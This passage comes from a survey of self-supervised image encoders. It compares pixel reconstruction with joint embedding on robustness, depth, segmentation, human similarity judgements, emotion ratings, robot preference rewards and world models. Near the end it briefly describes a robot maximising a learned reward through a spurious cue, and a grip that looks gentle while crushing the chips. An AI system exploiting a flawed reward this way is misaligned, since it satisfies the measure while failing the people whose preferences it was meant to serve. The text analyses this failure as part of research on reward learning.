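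The Gaussian-noise result is also puzzling. An encoder cannot predict independent noise in a hidden patch from the visible patches, so masked training does little to make it store that noise. Yet the masked autoencoder's accuracy fell by 27.3% on the noisy images. Noisy targets may have slowed its learning, which would be a different problem from the one the linear theory describes.

Joint embedding was not always robust either. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of SimCLR, a contrastive method, fell by as much as half under some corruptions, while a supervised network declined much less. Adding a mild form of the same corruption to the augmentations improved SimCLR in 54 of the 80 combinations of corruption and severity. On images with heavy fog, it raised accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1%.

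### Noise that both views share

Imitating the noise requires knowing what it looks like, which is easy when an experiment adds fog on purpose and harder with a real microscope. *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation* (Patil and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem. In microscope images the noise usually depends on brightness, and two crops of one noisy image carry the same noise. An encoder can therefore match the crops' embeddings by storing the noise pattern.

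They measured this directly on CIFAR-10 by giving trained encoders eight noisy versions of each clean test image and calculating how much of the variance in the representations came from the noise alone. Under strong Gaussian noise, the share averaged 11.5% across three standard joint-embedding methods.

The remedy changes only the views. It first learns a rescaling of brightness that makes the noise about equally strong in dark and bright regions. A ready-made denoiser then estimates the clean image. The method adds fresh random noise to each view separately, then reverses the rescaling, so the two views show the same cell with different noise. On the CIFAR-10 test, this reduced the noise share from 11.5% to 6.3%.

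The effect on real data was much larger. Patil and Wang used 32,266 fluorescence images of single cells, each labelled with one of seven stages of cell division. The new views raised SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy from 46.9% to 75.5%. The five joint-embedding methods they tested scored between 46.8% and 71.5% with standard views, and between 74.4% and 75.7% with the new ones. On these images, the choice of views mattered more than the choice of joint-embedding loss.

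When Patil and Wang left out the fresh noise, SimCLR stayed at 47.3%. When they kept the fresh noise but left out the rescaling, SimCLR reached 74.2%, but BYOL fell from 63.4% to 46.5%. The experiment shows that joint embedding can fill a representation with nuisance variation when the designer chooses the wrong augmentations. It can't show which family would do best on these cells, because Patil and Wang did not test a reconstruction model.

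### What DINOv3 and Pixio predict

The original masked autoencoder dates from 2021, and comparisons with it may reflect that design more than pixel prediction itself. A stronger test came in December 2025, when *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Pixio, a redesigned masked autoencoder, and compared it with DINOv3, one of the strongest joint-embedding encoders.

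DINOv3 descends from DINO and has a more elaborate loss. *Growing to See* (2026) gives the version for training on ImageNet as

$$L = L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{patch}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{spread}} .$$

A student network learns from a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. The teacher sorts each view of an image into a set of learned clusters, and $L_{\text{image}}$ measures how well the student predicts that assignment from a different view. For $L_{\text{patch}}$, the student receives an image with some patches hidden and predicts the teacher's assignments for them. $L_{\text{spread}}$ pushes the representations of different images apart. The full DINOv3 recipe also includes Gram anchoring, which, according to *DIME* (2026), prevents the patch-level features from deteriorating during long training.

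DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder both fill in hidden patches, but DINOv3's student network predicts the teacher network's embedding of each patch, while a masked autoencoder predicts the patch's pixels. If the teacher's embedding omits the exact texture of grass, the student doesn't have to predict it.

Pixio keeps the pixel loss and has no target in embedding space. Yang and colleagues made four changes around it.

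The original masked autoencoder's decoder has 8 blocks. Yang and colleagues suspected that this was too few to reconstruct an image well, so the last blocks of the encoder did part of the reconstruction. Consistent with this, in a released masked autoencoder with 32 encoder blocks, features from block 20 scored 38.4 on ADE20K, while those from the final block scored 35.1. ADE20K tests assigning every pixel in a photograph to a category, and the score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100. A 32-block decoder raised ImageNet accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%, measured with a classifier that labels each image by its ten nearest neighbours in the representation. Making the 32-block decoder 50% wider lowered accuracy to 49.0%, possibly because a powerful decoder leaves the encoder less to learn.

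**Larger masks.** A model can often fill a single masked patch by copying from its neighbours, so Pixio hides squares of four by four patches. Even two-by-two squares, with the rest of the original design unchanged, raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 35.3% to 54.3% and cut the error in estimating depth on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, from 0.431 to 0.362 metres. Eight-by-eight squares gave poor results because they left too little nearby context to predict their contents.

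A class token is an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. Increasing the number of class tokens from one to four raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1% and left depth error almost unchanged. The final model has eight.

Yang and colleagues trained on two billion web images, sampling more often those that an earlier model had reconstructed badly. This made the training images more varied by reducing the share of easy product photographs. The original masked autoencoder, trained on the same images, reached 37.9% on ImageNet, while a version of the new design reached 59.5%, so the data alone do not account for the improvement.

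Changing the mask size thus added 19 points even though the loss was still squared error on pixels, so the loss is only part of what determines the features. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the visible patches, results became substantially worse on all their tests. This training again rewards plain copying, which masking is meant to prevent.

### Pixio against DINOv3

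The main comparison used a Pixio encoder with 631 million parameters and a DINOv3 encoder with 841 million. For depth and segmentation, Yang and colleagues froze the encoders and trained either a linear readout or a larger network on top.

| Test | Original MAE | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 depth error, linear readout (lower is better) | 0.595 | 0.559 | 0.366 |
| NYUv2 depth error, larger readout (lower is better) | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
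| ADE20K segmentation, linear readout | 35.2 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| ADE20K segmentation, larger readout | 37.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Robot learning, average score | not tested | 75.3 | 78.4 |

Pixio's clearest lead is in depth estimation. Its error is 35% lower than DINOv3's with a linear readout, but only 16% lower with the larger readout. DINOv3's features evidently contain a good deal of depth information in a form that a linear readout cannot use. When Yang and colleagues trained each encoder in full on synthetic depth data, the two models were about equal on NYUv2, and DINOv3 was slightly better on KITTI, a set of driving scenes. They expected the KITTI result because, unlike the makers of the earlier DINOv2, they had not added large numbers of driving photographs to their training data.

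The segmentation scores matter more for the dispute about semantics because the task requires a category for every pixel. With a linear readout, the original masked autoencoder scored 15 points below DINOv3, while Pixio matches DINOv3. Since Pixio also predicts pixels, the older model's lower score was not an unavoidable result of that objective.

The robot scores are averages over four sets of simulated control tasks, and DINOv3 was ahead on one of them. Yang and colleagues also chose the best type of readout for each encoder, so the policy networks differed as well as the encoders. The three-point lead is therefore weak evidence that pixel prediction suits robots better.

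The 631-million-parameter Pixio in the table was distilled from a 5.4-billion-parameter model trained on pixels, meaning that it was trained to match the larger model's embeddings. Its encoder therefore learned by predicting embeddings, although those embeddings came from a pixel-trained model. The larger model is more direct evidence for pixel prediction. Its depth error with a linear readout was 0.360, and it also scored 50.2 on ADE20K.

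Pixio did worse than DINOv3 at recognising objects when tested on ImageNet with a linear probe, but the gap narrowed considerably once Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the last encoder block. They point out that DINOv3's training data included the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, repeated so often that they made up 10% of the total. Yang and colleagues deliberately left ImageNet images out of Pixio's training data.

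This confound could be large. When Yang and colleagues trained their own design on ImageNet images alone, its nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 77.2%, compared with 59.5% when they trained it on their web images with the same objective and number of examples. Depth estimates were better with the web images, with an error of 0.321 rather than 0.395. But they did not train DINOv3 on the web images, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of its lead would remain.

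### Which variables each objective favours

In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) removed the difference in data by training each method on frames from the same collection of human-action videos. They used the same encoder architecture and 80,000 updates for each method, then froze the encoders and trained small readouts. Besides the masked autoencoder and DINOv2, they tested I-JEPA, which predicts the embeddings of hidden regions from the visible part of the same image and doesn't need hand-designed augmentations such as recolouring.

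| Variable | MAE (pixels) | I-JEPA (embeddings) | DINOv2 (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object category, ImageNet accuracy | 42.7% | 48.3% | 62.2% |
| Category of each pixel, ADE20K | 10.2 | 14.3 | 25.0 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| Camera rotation between frames, accuracy | 86.2% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| Camera movement between frames, accuracy | 25.1% | 10.8% | 11.1% |
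| Tracking points through a video | 70.3 | 66.4 | 66.0 |

None of these models was trained on ImageNet, yet DINOv2 still led the masked autoencoder by 19.5 points on it. The confound in the Pixio comparison is therefore unlikely to fully explain DINOv3's lead in recognition. This fits the usual view, which *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) repeats, that pixel prediction tends to produce less semantically abstract features.

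The study also put pixel prediction at a disadvantage by training for only 80,000 updates, which is short by current standards, because masked autoencoders learn slowly. Equal numbers of updates also do not mean equal computation, since the methods process different numbers of views. Englert and Dubbelman limit their conclusions to this training budget. They also used the standard masked autoencoder, without Pixio's changes, which probably helps explain why DINOv2 beat it on depth here while Pixio beat DINOv3.

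The camera results are harder to attribute to the budget, because the slow learner scored about 40 points higher on them. Cropping may explain part of the gap. Two crops of a photograph show the scene from slightly different positions and at different scales, so training a model to give them the same representation encourages it to discard the information that reveals how the camera moved. But I-JEPA doesn't train on matched crops, and it had the lowest rotation accuracy.

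The prediction target itself may be responsible. A model has to represent exactly where a table's edge is to draw it in the right pixels. A learned embedding can omit that exact position, in which case the loss does not require the encoder to keep it. V-JEPA, which predicts embeddings of hidden parts of video clips, still reached 83.8% on camera rotation, although Englert and Dubbelman tested it with an additional module that had learned from the clips. Predicting embeddings evidently does not rule out learning geometry when the training data contain motion.

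Object categories and spatial layout can both be value-relevant. Someone supervising a kitchen robot cares whether the object beside the flame is a towel or a pan, and also how many centimetres away it is. An encoder chosen for its ImageNet score could be much worse at judging that distance than a model with a lower score.

Yang and colleagues argue that pixels introduce less human bias than other targets, because people decide only which pictures to take, not which features to ignore. But in their experiments, masks of two by two patches tended to give better depth estimates and masks of four by four better segmentation, and varying the size during training did not combine the benefits. The choice of mask therefore still favours some variables over others, though less obviously than the choice of augmentation does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that random masking is an artificial distortion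 with its own biases, and they propose predicting future video frames instead.

A developer can also combine the two objectives. When Englert and Dubbelman added the masked autoencoder's pixel loss to DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.2% to 62.8%, and all three segmentation scores improved by less than one point. Such small gains could be partly chance. Adding a pixel loss on video had a much larger effect on camera rotation, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 81.6%, while ImageNet accuracy was 62.7%. A model trained on video pixels alone did better still on rotation, at 90.7%, and the combined model was no better than DINOv2 at tracking points. A reconstruction term can push the useful signal out of the representation in a narrow linear model, but in these much wider encoders it added information about the camera without reducing recognition accuracy.

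## Predicting human judgements and preferences

Researchers can check an object's category or its distance from the camera against a right answer. But much of what people care about can only be learned by asking them, such as whether two things are alike, how a picture makes them feel, or which of two ways of clearing a table they prefer. Researchers have used people's answers both to test encoders and to train them.

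### The odd-one-out test

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested encoders on a task from cognitive science in which a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Hebart and colleagues had collected 1.46 million such choices from 5,301 online workers, using THINGS, a set of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object.

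The odd one out is obvious among a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure this disagreement, Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated that no model could match more than 67.2% of the choices, compared with a third for random guessing.

For each set of three pictures in the test, a network computes a representation of each picture and the cosine similarity of each pair. The picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. If the similarities are 0.7 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and candelabra, and 0.1 for dog and candelabra, the network's answer is the candelabra.

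A second version of the test first passes every representation $x_i$ through a matrix $W$, which Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to people's choices and then scored on objects it had not seen. The fitting needs probabilities, which come from the new similarities $S_{ij} = (Wx_i)^\top (Wx_j)$:

$$p(\text{1 and 2 are the closest pair}) = \frac{e^{S_{12}}}{e^{S_{12}} + e^{S_{13}} + e^{S_{23}}} .$$

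Similarities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give the cat and dog a probability of 46%. Fitting adjusts $W$ to raise the probability of the pairs that people chose. The raw test measures how the encoder arranges objects by default, while the version with $W$ is a linear probe for the human arrangement.

### Odd-one-out scores by training objective

The networks below are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the training objective. Some other training settings differ, because Muttenthaler and colleagues used networks that other groups had already trained.

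| Training objective | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out, raw | Odd-one-out, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving jigsaw puzzles made from the image | 48.6% | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| Guessing how far the image has been rotated | 54.9% | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Joint embedding without negatives (Barlow Twins) | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| Joint embedding without negatives (SwAV) | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| Contrastive (MoCo v2) | 66.4% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
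| Contrastive (SimCLR) | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| Labels, usual classification loss | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |

The two contrastive networks score about five points higher on agreement with people than the two joint-embedding networks without negatives, despite lower ImageNet accuracy. Across all models in the study, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and raw odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. Recognition accuracy, which most comparisons of reconstruction and joint embedding use, is therefore a poor guide to whether an encoder groups things as people do.

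Training on labels gives the best raw score in the table, partly because Muttenthaler and colleagues reported the better of two layers for label-trained networks. The advantage disappears with a linear probe on the same layer in every network. A contrastive network trained without labels contains as much linearly readable information about these choices as one trained on a thousand categories.

The loss function also matters when the target stays the same. A ResNet-50 trained on the labels with squared error was as accurate on ImageNet (77.1%) as one trained with the usual loss, but its probed odd-one-out accuracy was 49.9%, lower than even the jigsaw network's.

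Larger and more varied training data raised the scores further. Models trained on images with captions, and one trained on about three billion labelled images, scored 60% to 61.5% with a probe. Since captions and labels gave almost the same result, the variety of the data is a more likely cause than the objective. Making ImageNet models larger did not help.

The study has no model that predicts pixels, so it can't place reconstruction in this ranking.

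### Choosing the closer of two images

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) did include a masked autoencoder. In its two-alternative choice test, a person sees a reference picture and two variants, and picks the variant that looks more like the reference. An image generator made all three pictures from the same prompt, such as "An image of a [category]", so they usually show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour or number of items.

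Fu and colleagues wanted judgements that people make instantly and agree on. They started with 100,000 triplets and, over ten rounds of voting, dropped any triplet on which people disagreed. The remaining 20,019 have seven unanimous votes on average, so a model could in principle score 100%. The THINGS test data, by contrast, include disagreements.

A model's choice is the variant whose representation has the smaller cosine distance from the reference's. The choices of DINO, a joint-embedding model, differed from people's on about 10% of triplets. Fu and colleagues combined the best-performing encoders, DINO and two models trained to match images with captions, into one measure and left out the masked autoencoder.

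This evidence against pixel prediction is mild because the cosine distance came from the class token, which a masked autoencoder's loss shapes only indirectly. The test also used no trained readout, which puts a masked autoencoder at a disadvantage.

*Generative Uncertainty as a Self-supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning* (2026) compares people's judgements of how similar two videos are with the cosine similarity of the videos' representations. The models tested include V-JEPA 2.1, which predicts embeddings, and VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder. Learned masks that keep only some of the features improved agreement with people across the models tested. If discarding features helps, the representations already contained the information people use, but other features obscured it in the cosine similarity.

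Fu and colleagues then tuned the combined encoders on people's choices. Their loss is zero when the preferred variant is closer to the reference than the other variant by at least 0.05, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Adjusting about 0.67% of each model's parameters raised agreement with people's choices to 96.16% on held-out triplets. The tuned measure gives more weight than standard image embeddings to layout and to colour, which joint-embedding training often suppresses.

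"Human similarity" covers several variables. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that the middle layers of small networks best predict whether a distorted picture looks like the original, whereas the final layers best match people's odd-one-out choices. A developer has to decide which of these judgements a system needs to predict.

### Emotion ratings

People's feelings about a scene are closer to value than their judgements of similarity are. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested how well 180 networks that had learned nothing about emotion could predict these feelings. They used 900 photographs that people had rated for arousal (how strongly the picture affects them), valence (how pleasant it is) and beauty. Each rating is an average across 100 to 110 people, according to *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from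 Visual Aesthetics* (2024).

The procedure is again a linear probe. Conwell and colleagues fitted a linear readout to all the photographs but one, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every photograph. They then corrected the result for noise in the ratings:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{r^2}{r_{\text{split}}^2} .$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and $r_{\text{split}}$ measures how well the average ratings of one half of the people predict those of the other half. For arousal, 72 networks trained to recognise ImageNet objects had an average $r$ of 0.688, and $r_{\text{split}}$ was 0.963, which gives a share of about 0.51. The average shares for valence and beauty were 0.45 and 0.57. The best model trained on vision alone explained a share of 0.73, averaged over these ratings and a second set of beauty ratings.

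Networks trained with labels predicted the ratings no better than self-supervised ones. Training made a large difference, and every trained network beat its random-weight counterpart on every rating. The deepest layers, furthest from the pixels, gave the best predictions.

The study's most controlled comparison used 24 networks with the same encoder architecture and training images but different visual tasks. Those trained to recognise objects and scenes predicted feelings best overall, which makes sense if feelings depend mostly on what a picture shows. Simple statistics of colour and texture do much worse. *SpiderNets* (2025), a study of fear of spiders, reports that they explained only about 20% of the variance in valence in earlier work. It also reports a score of 0.87 for the best models trained on both images and language in the survey by Conwell and colleagues. Their lead may come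 from the captions as much as from the objective, since a caption can identify a gathering as a funeral.

Arousal, or strength of feeling, is still hard to predict, even for recent vision-language models. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compares seven of these models with human ratings. It reports an average correlation of 0.87 for love, close to the human ceiling of 0.93, but 0.52 for arousal, where the ceiling was 0.85. A system that has to notice when people would find a scene alarming needs to predict arousal more than love.

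### Tuning encoders on odd-one-out choices

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used human choices to change the encoders themselves. There are too few human choices to retrain a large network directly, so they first built a teacher. They took an encoder trained on images and text and fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS choices and to how uncertain people were about them. The teacher matched 61.7% of choices on test triplets.

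They then used the teacher to sort the ImageNet photographs into broad clusters and drew many new triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to each pair in a triplet. They fine-tuned other encoders to reproduce those probabilities, penalizing large changes to the encoders' original weights. They called the method AligNet.

In one test, 473 people picked the odd one out from sets of three pictures at several levels of detail. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, an image classifier matched people's choices on 36.1% of triplets, barely above chance. DINOv2, trained without labels, matched them on 57.4%. A classification loss rewards separating dogs from fish and lizards from ferns, but it does not reward placing dogs nearer to fish than to ferns. The classifier placed lizards close to some plants and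 fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Training on labels can therefore miss even the basic distinction between animals and plants.

After tuning, the encoders scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on these triplets. They only had to match the majority, and one person agrees with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. The encoders had originally been trained by classification, captioning or self-supervision, and tuning made their representations much more alike. On broad categories, the tuning mattered more than the original objective.

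The gains were smaller for fine distinctions within a category. DINO already scored 62.9% there, and no tuned model did better.

### Learning a reward from preferences between videos

A similarity judgement doesn't show which outcome a person wants. To learn to produce that outcome, a robot needs a reward to maximise, which is a number that scores how well things are going. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares pairs of behaviours and picks the better one in each, and a network is trained to output rewards that agree with those choices. When the input is video, the network has to learn from a few hundred choices both which features matter and how much.

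Learning the features beforehand from another source can reduce the number of answers people must give. Brown and colleagues (2020), for example, pretrained reward features on several self-supervised tasks. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *What Matters to You?* that such substitute tasks use no input from the person and can leave out what that person cares about. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses all the human feedback to learn the representation, then computes the reward without further training.

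A person first ranks sets of three videos. RAPL treats the best video, $i$, as an anchor and tunes the encoder until the second-best, $j$, lies closer to it than the worst, $k$:

$$P(j \text{ closer than } k) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}} .$$

If the distances $d$ are 1 and 2, the probability is 73%. Training raises it by reducing the first distance or increasing the second.

Optimal transport measures the distance between two videos by matching their frames so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Suppose each video has two frames, each carrying half the weight. The robot's first frame has a mismatch of 0.1 with the other video's first frame and 0.8 with its second. The robot's second frame has a mismatch of 0.9 with the other video's first frame and 0.2 with its second. The best plan pairs first with first and second with second, for a total of (0.1 + 0.2)/2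 = 0.15.

The reward uses the same plan, this time between the robot's video and a demonstration of preferred behaviour:

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} c_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'} ,$$

where $c_{t,t'}$ is the cost of matching the robot's frame $t$ with the demonstration's frame $t'$, and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the weight the plan moves between them. In the example the two frames earn −0.05 and −0.10. The robot earns more the closer its frames come to the demonstration, measured only in the features that the person's rankings made important.

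### RAPL with a simulated user

Tian and colleagues first tested RAPL in simulation. A program with a known reward ranked the triplets in place of a person, so they could check the learned reward against the true one. In the main task, the user wants a Franka robot arm to push two objects to a goal together, not one at a time. RAPL learned from 150 ranked triplets.

To isolate the effect of the representation, they computed the same transport-based reward with encoders not trained on preferences. They also trained an ordinary RLHF reward model on the same 150 triplets. The table gives the average rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one over 100 videos. A value of 1 means both rewards rank the moments of a video in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The second task adds irrelevant objects and colours, and the third applies rewards learned from videos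 of the Franka arm to a different arm, a Kuka.

| How the reward's encoder learned | Grouping | With distractors | On the Kuka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels, then preferences (RAPL) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet labels, then preferences (RLHF) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet labels only | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Masked pixels | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Masked pixels, then images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
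| Video contrast and matching with language (R3M) | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

A robot trained on RAPL's reward succeeded at grouping about 70% of the time, as often as one trained on the true reward. All the alternatives succeeded about 10% of the time or less. With distractors, RAPL's success rate was about 65%.

Predicting masked pixels gave a useless reward here, but so did training on labels and on language. The masked-pixel encoder also has a different architecture from the others, so small differences between these rows mean little. RAPL and the encoder trained only on ImageNet labels are a cleaner comparison because both start from the same ResNet-18 network.

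RAPL adjusted only the last linear layer of that network, so everything its reward depends on was already linearly readable in features learned from object labels. The value-relevant feature had too little weight in the distance, and 150 rankings were enough to find it. Even 25 rankings gave a success rate of about 45%.

In a simpler simulated world, the user wants the robot to push an object to a goal without entering an off-limits zone. One plausible alternative reward came from an encoder trained on 500 demonstrations to match corresponding moments of different videos. This reward rose as the object neared the goal, even when the robot went through the off-limits zone. The encoder had learned to track progress, which all the demonstrations share, but had missed the constraint.

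RAPL and RLHF use the same number of rankings, but the comparison is still uneven because RAPL's reward also uses ten expert video demonstrations. The RLHF model maps an image directly to a reward, so it neither needs nor uses demonstrations. Part of RAPL's advantage may come from these videos.

### Real rankings for a robot arm

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended RAPL to a real robot arm and real human feedback in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, put a fork gently into a bowl without touching the tines, and lift a bag of chips by its edge to avoid crushing them. The robot had already learned each task from 100 demonstrations that mixed good and bad habits.

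For each task, the user ranked only 20 sets of the robot's own videos, and RAPL learned a reward from these rankings. Tian and colleagues used the reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, then used those to fine-tune the robot's behaviour. The user judged the result in 15 arrangements of each task, and the scores are the share of runs that were acceptable.

| Source of the rankings used for fine-tuning | Cup | Fork | Bag |
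|---|---|---|---|
| None (original behaviour) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| RLHF reward, from 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| RLHF reward, from 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reward from a masked-pixel encoder | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reward from R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two runs, so the small leads in the table could be luck. RAPL, which uses 20 human rankings, averages 0.67 across the tasks. That matches fine-tuning on five times as many rankings and is well above the 0.27 of an RLHF reward learned from the same 20. Ranking is slow, with 200 rankings for one task taking about a day.

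On this robot, the masked-pixel encoder, which was trained to reproduce pixels, did better than R3M, averaging 0.37 against 0.17. Both learned from the same collection of first-person videos, but their architectures differ, so we can't firmly attribute the gap to their training objectives.

### Copying people's mistakes

Tuning on human judgements might pass on human errors along with human values. The AligNet paper acknowledges that people's judgements contain flaws and contradictions and may vary across individuals and cultures, and that perfect agreement with them may not be desirable.

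Muttenthaler and colleagues' results on tasks other than the similarity judgements give some reason to think that the benefits of tuning outweighed the errors. With a single labelled example per category, tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, it improved accuracy for every model, by up to 9.5 points. Tuning that mostly spread mistakes would be unlikely to produce these gains. But the labels in these tests also come from people, so the tests would not reveal an error that nearly everyone shares.

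Tuning also made the encoders' uncertainty track people's hesitation more closely. On the broad-category triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before tuning and about 0.5 afterwards. A model that learns which judgements people are unsure about is less likely to treat those judgements as settled than one that learns only the majority's answer.

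A subtler problem is the loss of distinctions that the human judgements did not test. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes that the THINGS triplets combine objects at random, so the choices mostly reflect broad categories, and fitting them emphasises these over finer ones. An encoder tuned this way could treat two mushrooms as nearly identical although one is poisonous. The remedy is to also reward the encoder for keeping its original local structure. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) reports that a fit with such an extra term agreed better with people and did better on other vision tasks.

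Changing the loss can't correct a person's judgement about something they couldn't see. The user who ranked videos of the chip bag was judging the grip because the chips were hidden inside. If a grip looked gentle but crushed the chips, the user would still rank it higher, and it would get a higher reward. The SmartVault's human simulator fails in the same way.

### Causal confusion

A learned reward can also be wrong even when every ranking it was trained on is correct. Causal confusion occurs when a model bases its predictions on a feature that merely accompanies the preferred outcome, rather than the one that makes people prefer it. If the robot's arm finishes on the left in most of the good videos, "arm on the left" may explain the rankings as well as "objects pushed together" does. A robot trained on a reward for arm position could then move its arm to the left without pushing the objects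 together.

This is more likely when there are few rankings. Suppose an irrelevant feature matches the person's preference in 90% of comparisons. The chance that it matches in all 20 of 20 independent comparisons is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If an encoder contains 50 such features, about six of them will fit the data perfectly. With 150 comparisons, each feature's chance of a perfect fit falls to about one in seven million. RAPL's main attraction is that it can learn from 20 rankings, but using so few exposes it to this problem.

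Tian and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most affected each representation. With 150 rankings, the RLHF model relied heavily on the robot arm and the background. With 300, it shifted slightly towards the objects but still responded strongly to the arm. With 150 rankings, RAPL responded mainly to the objects, the point of contact and the goal. Such maps show where a representation gets its information, but not whether the reward uses it correctly.

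Changing the robot is a stronger test, because a reward that depends on the look of the Franka arm should fail on the Kuka. RAPL's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.59 to 0.47, but the Kuka still learned to group objects about as well as it did with the true reward. The distractor task shows that RAPL can also ignore colours irrelevant to the preference.

Both tests involve features that were constant or irrelevant during training. Neither covers the harder case of a feature that correlated with the preference in the ranked videos but later stopped doing so. The simulated user also ranked videos by a known reward, so these experiments reveal little about the effect of mistaken answers. Tian and colleagues call for methods that tolerate noisy feedback and choose their questions strategically. One well-chosen question would be enough to distinguish the two explanations, such as asking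 the user to rank a video with the objects together and the arm on the right against one with the objects apart and the arm on the left.

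## Six image encoders compared in one robot world model

RAPL scores videos of what a robot has already done. To estimate what would happen if the robot did something else, developers can use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from past observations and a chosen action. A world model can help a robot plan. It can also let developers test a policy, the program that picks the robot's actions, without running it in the real world.

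Many robot world models predict an encoder's representation of the next frame, which a decoder then turns into an image. The encoder usually comes from an image autoencoder. In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that predicting pixels often conflicts with planning. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of encoder by training the same world model on the representations of six encoders.

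### What the world model learns to predict

The training dataset was Bridge V2, which contains about 60,000 demonstrations by one type of robot arm. A frozen encoder turns each frame into a grid of numbers, which the world model processes as 256 pieces. A transition model takes the representations of two past frames and the arm's actions, and generates the representation of the next frame. It then adds this prediction to the history and repeats the process.

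The transition model is a diffusion transformer, which learns to recover a clean representation from a noisy one. Let $z$ be the true representation of the next frame, $\epsilon$ random noise, and $\tau$ the noise level, between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture $z_\tau = (1-\tau)z + \tau\epsilon$, the history $h$ and the actions $a$, and training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(z_\tau, \tau, h, a) - (\epsilon - z)\rVert^2 .$$

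Since the network is given $z_\tau$, predicting $\epsilon - z$ is equivalent to predicting $z$. At $\tau = 1$ the mixture is pure noise, so the network has to predict $z$ from the history and the actions alone.

The loss is still a squared error, so whatever fills most of the representation gets most of the weight, as with pixels. Changing the encoder therefore changes what the world model learns, even if the loss formula stays the same.

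Nilaksh and colleagues kept the data, the core of the transition model and the training settings fixed, and changed only the encoder and its decoding path. (Some representations also needed a wider output layer and a different noise schedule.)

### How the six encoders learned

The SD3 VAE comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, and Cosmos comes from Nvidia's world-model software. Both learned mainly by reproducing images. A VAE, or variational autoencoder, adds noise to its representation during training and penalises representations that stray far from a standard bell curve, which makes the representations easier to generate.

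The study also counts VA-VAE as a reconstruction encoder, but it is a hybrid. In *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) trained it to reproduce images while keeping its representation similar to that of another, frozen encoder. They weighted the similarity term to influence training about as much as the reconstruction term. They tried both a masked autoencoder and DINOv2 as the frozen encoder, and *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) describes VA-VAE as using DINOv2.

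Nilaksh and colleagues call the other three encoders semantic. V-JEPA 2.1, which predicts embeddings, learned from both video clips and images. Its predecessor applied the loss only to hidden patches. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found in *V-JEPA 2.1* that applying it to visible patches as well raised the segmentation score on ADE20K from 22.2 to 33.8, but lowered action-recognition accuracy from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the loss at several encoder layers recovered almost all of that accuracy.

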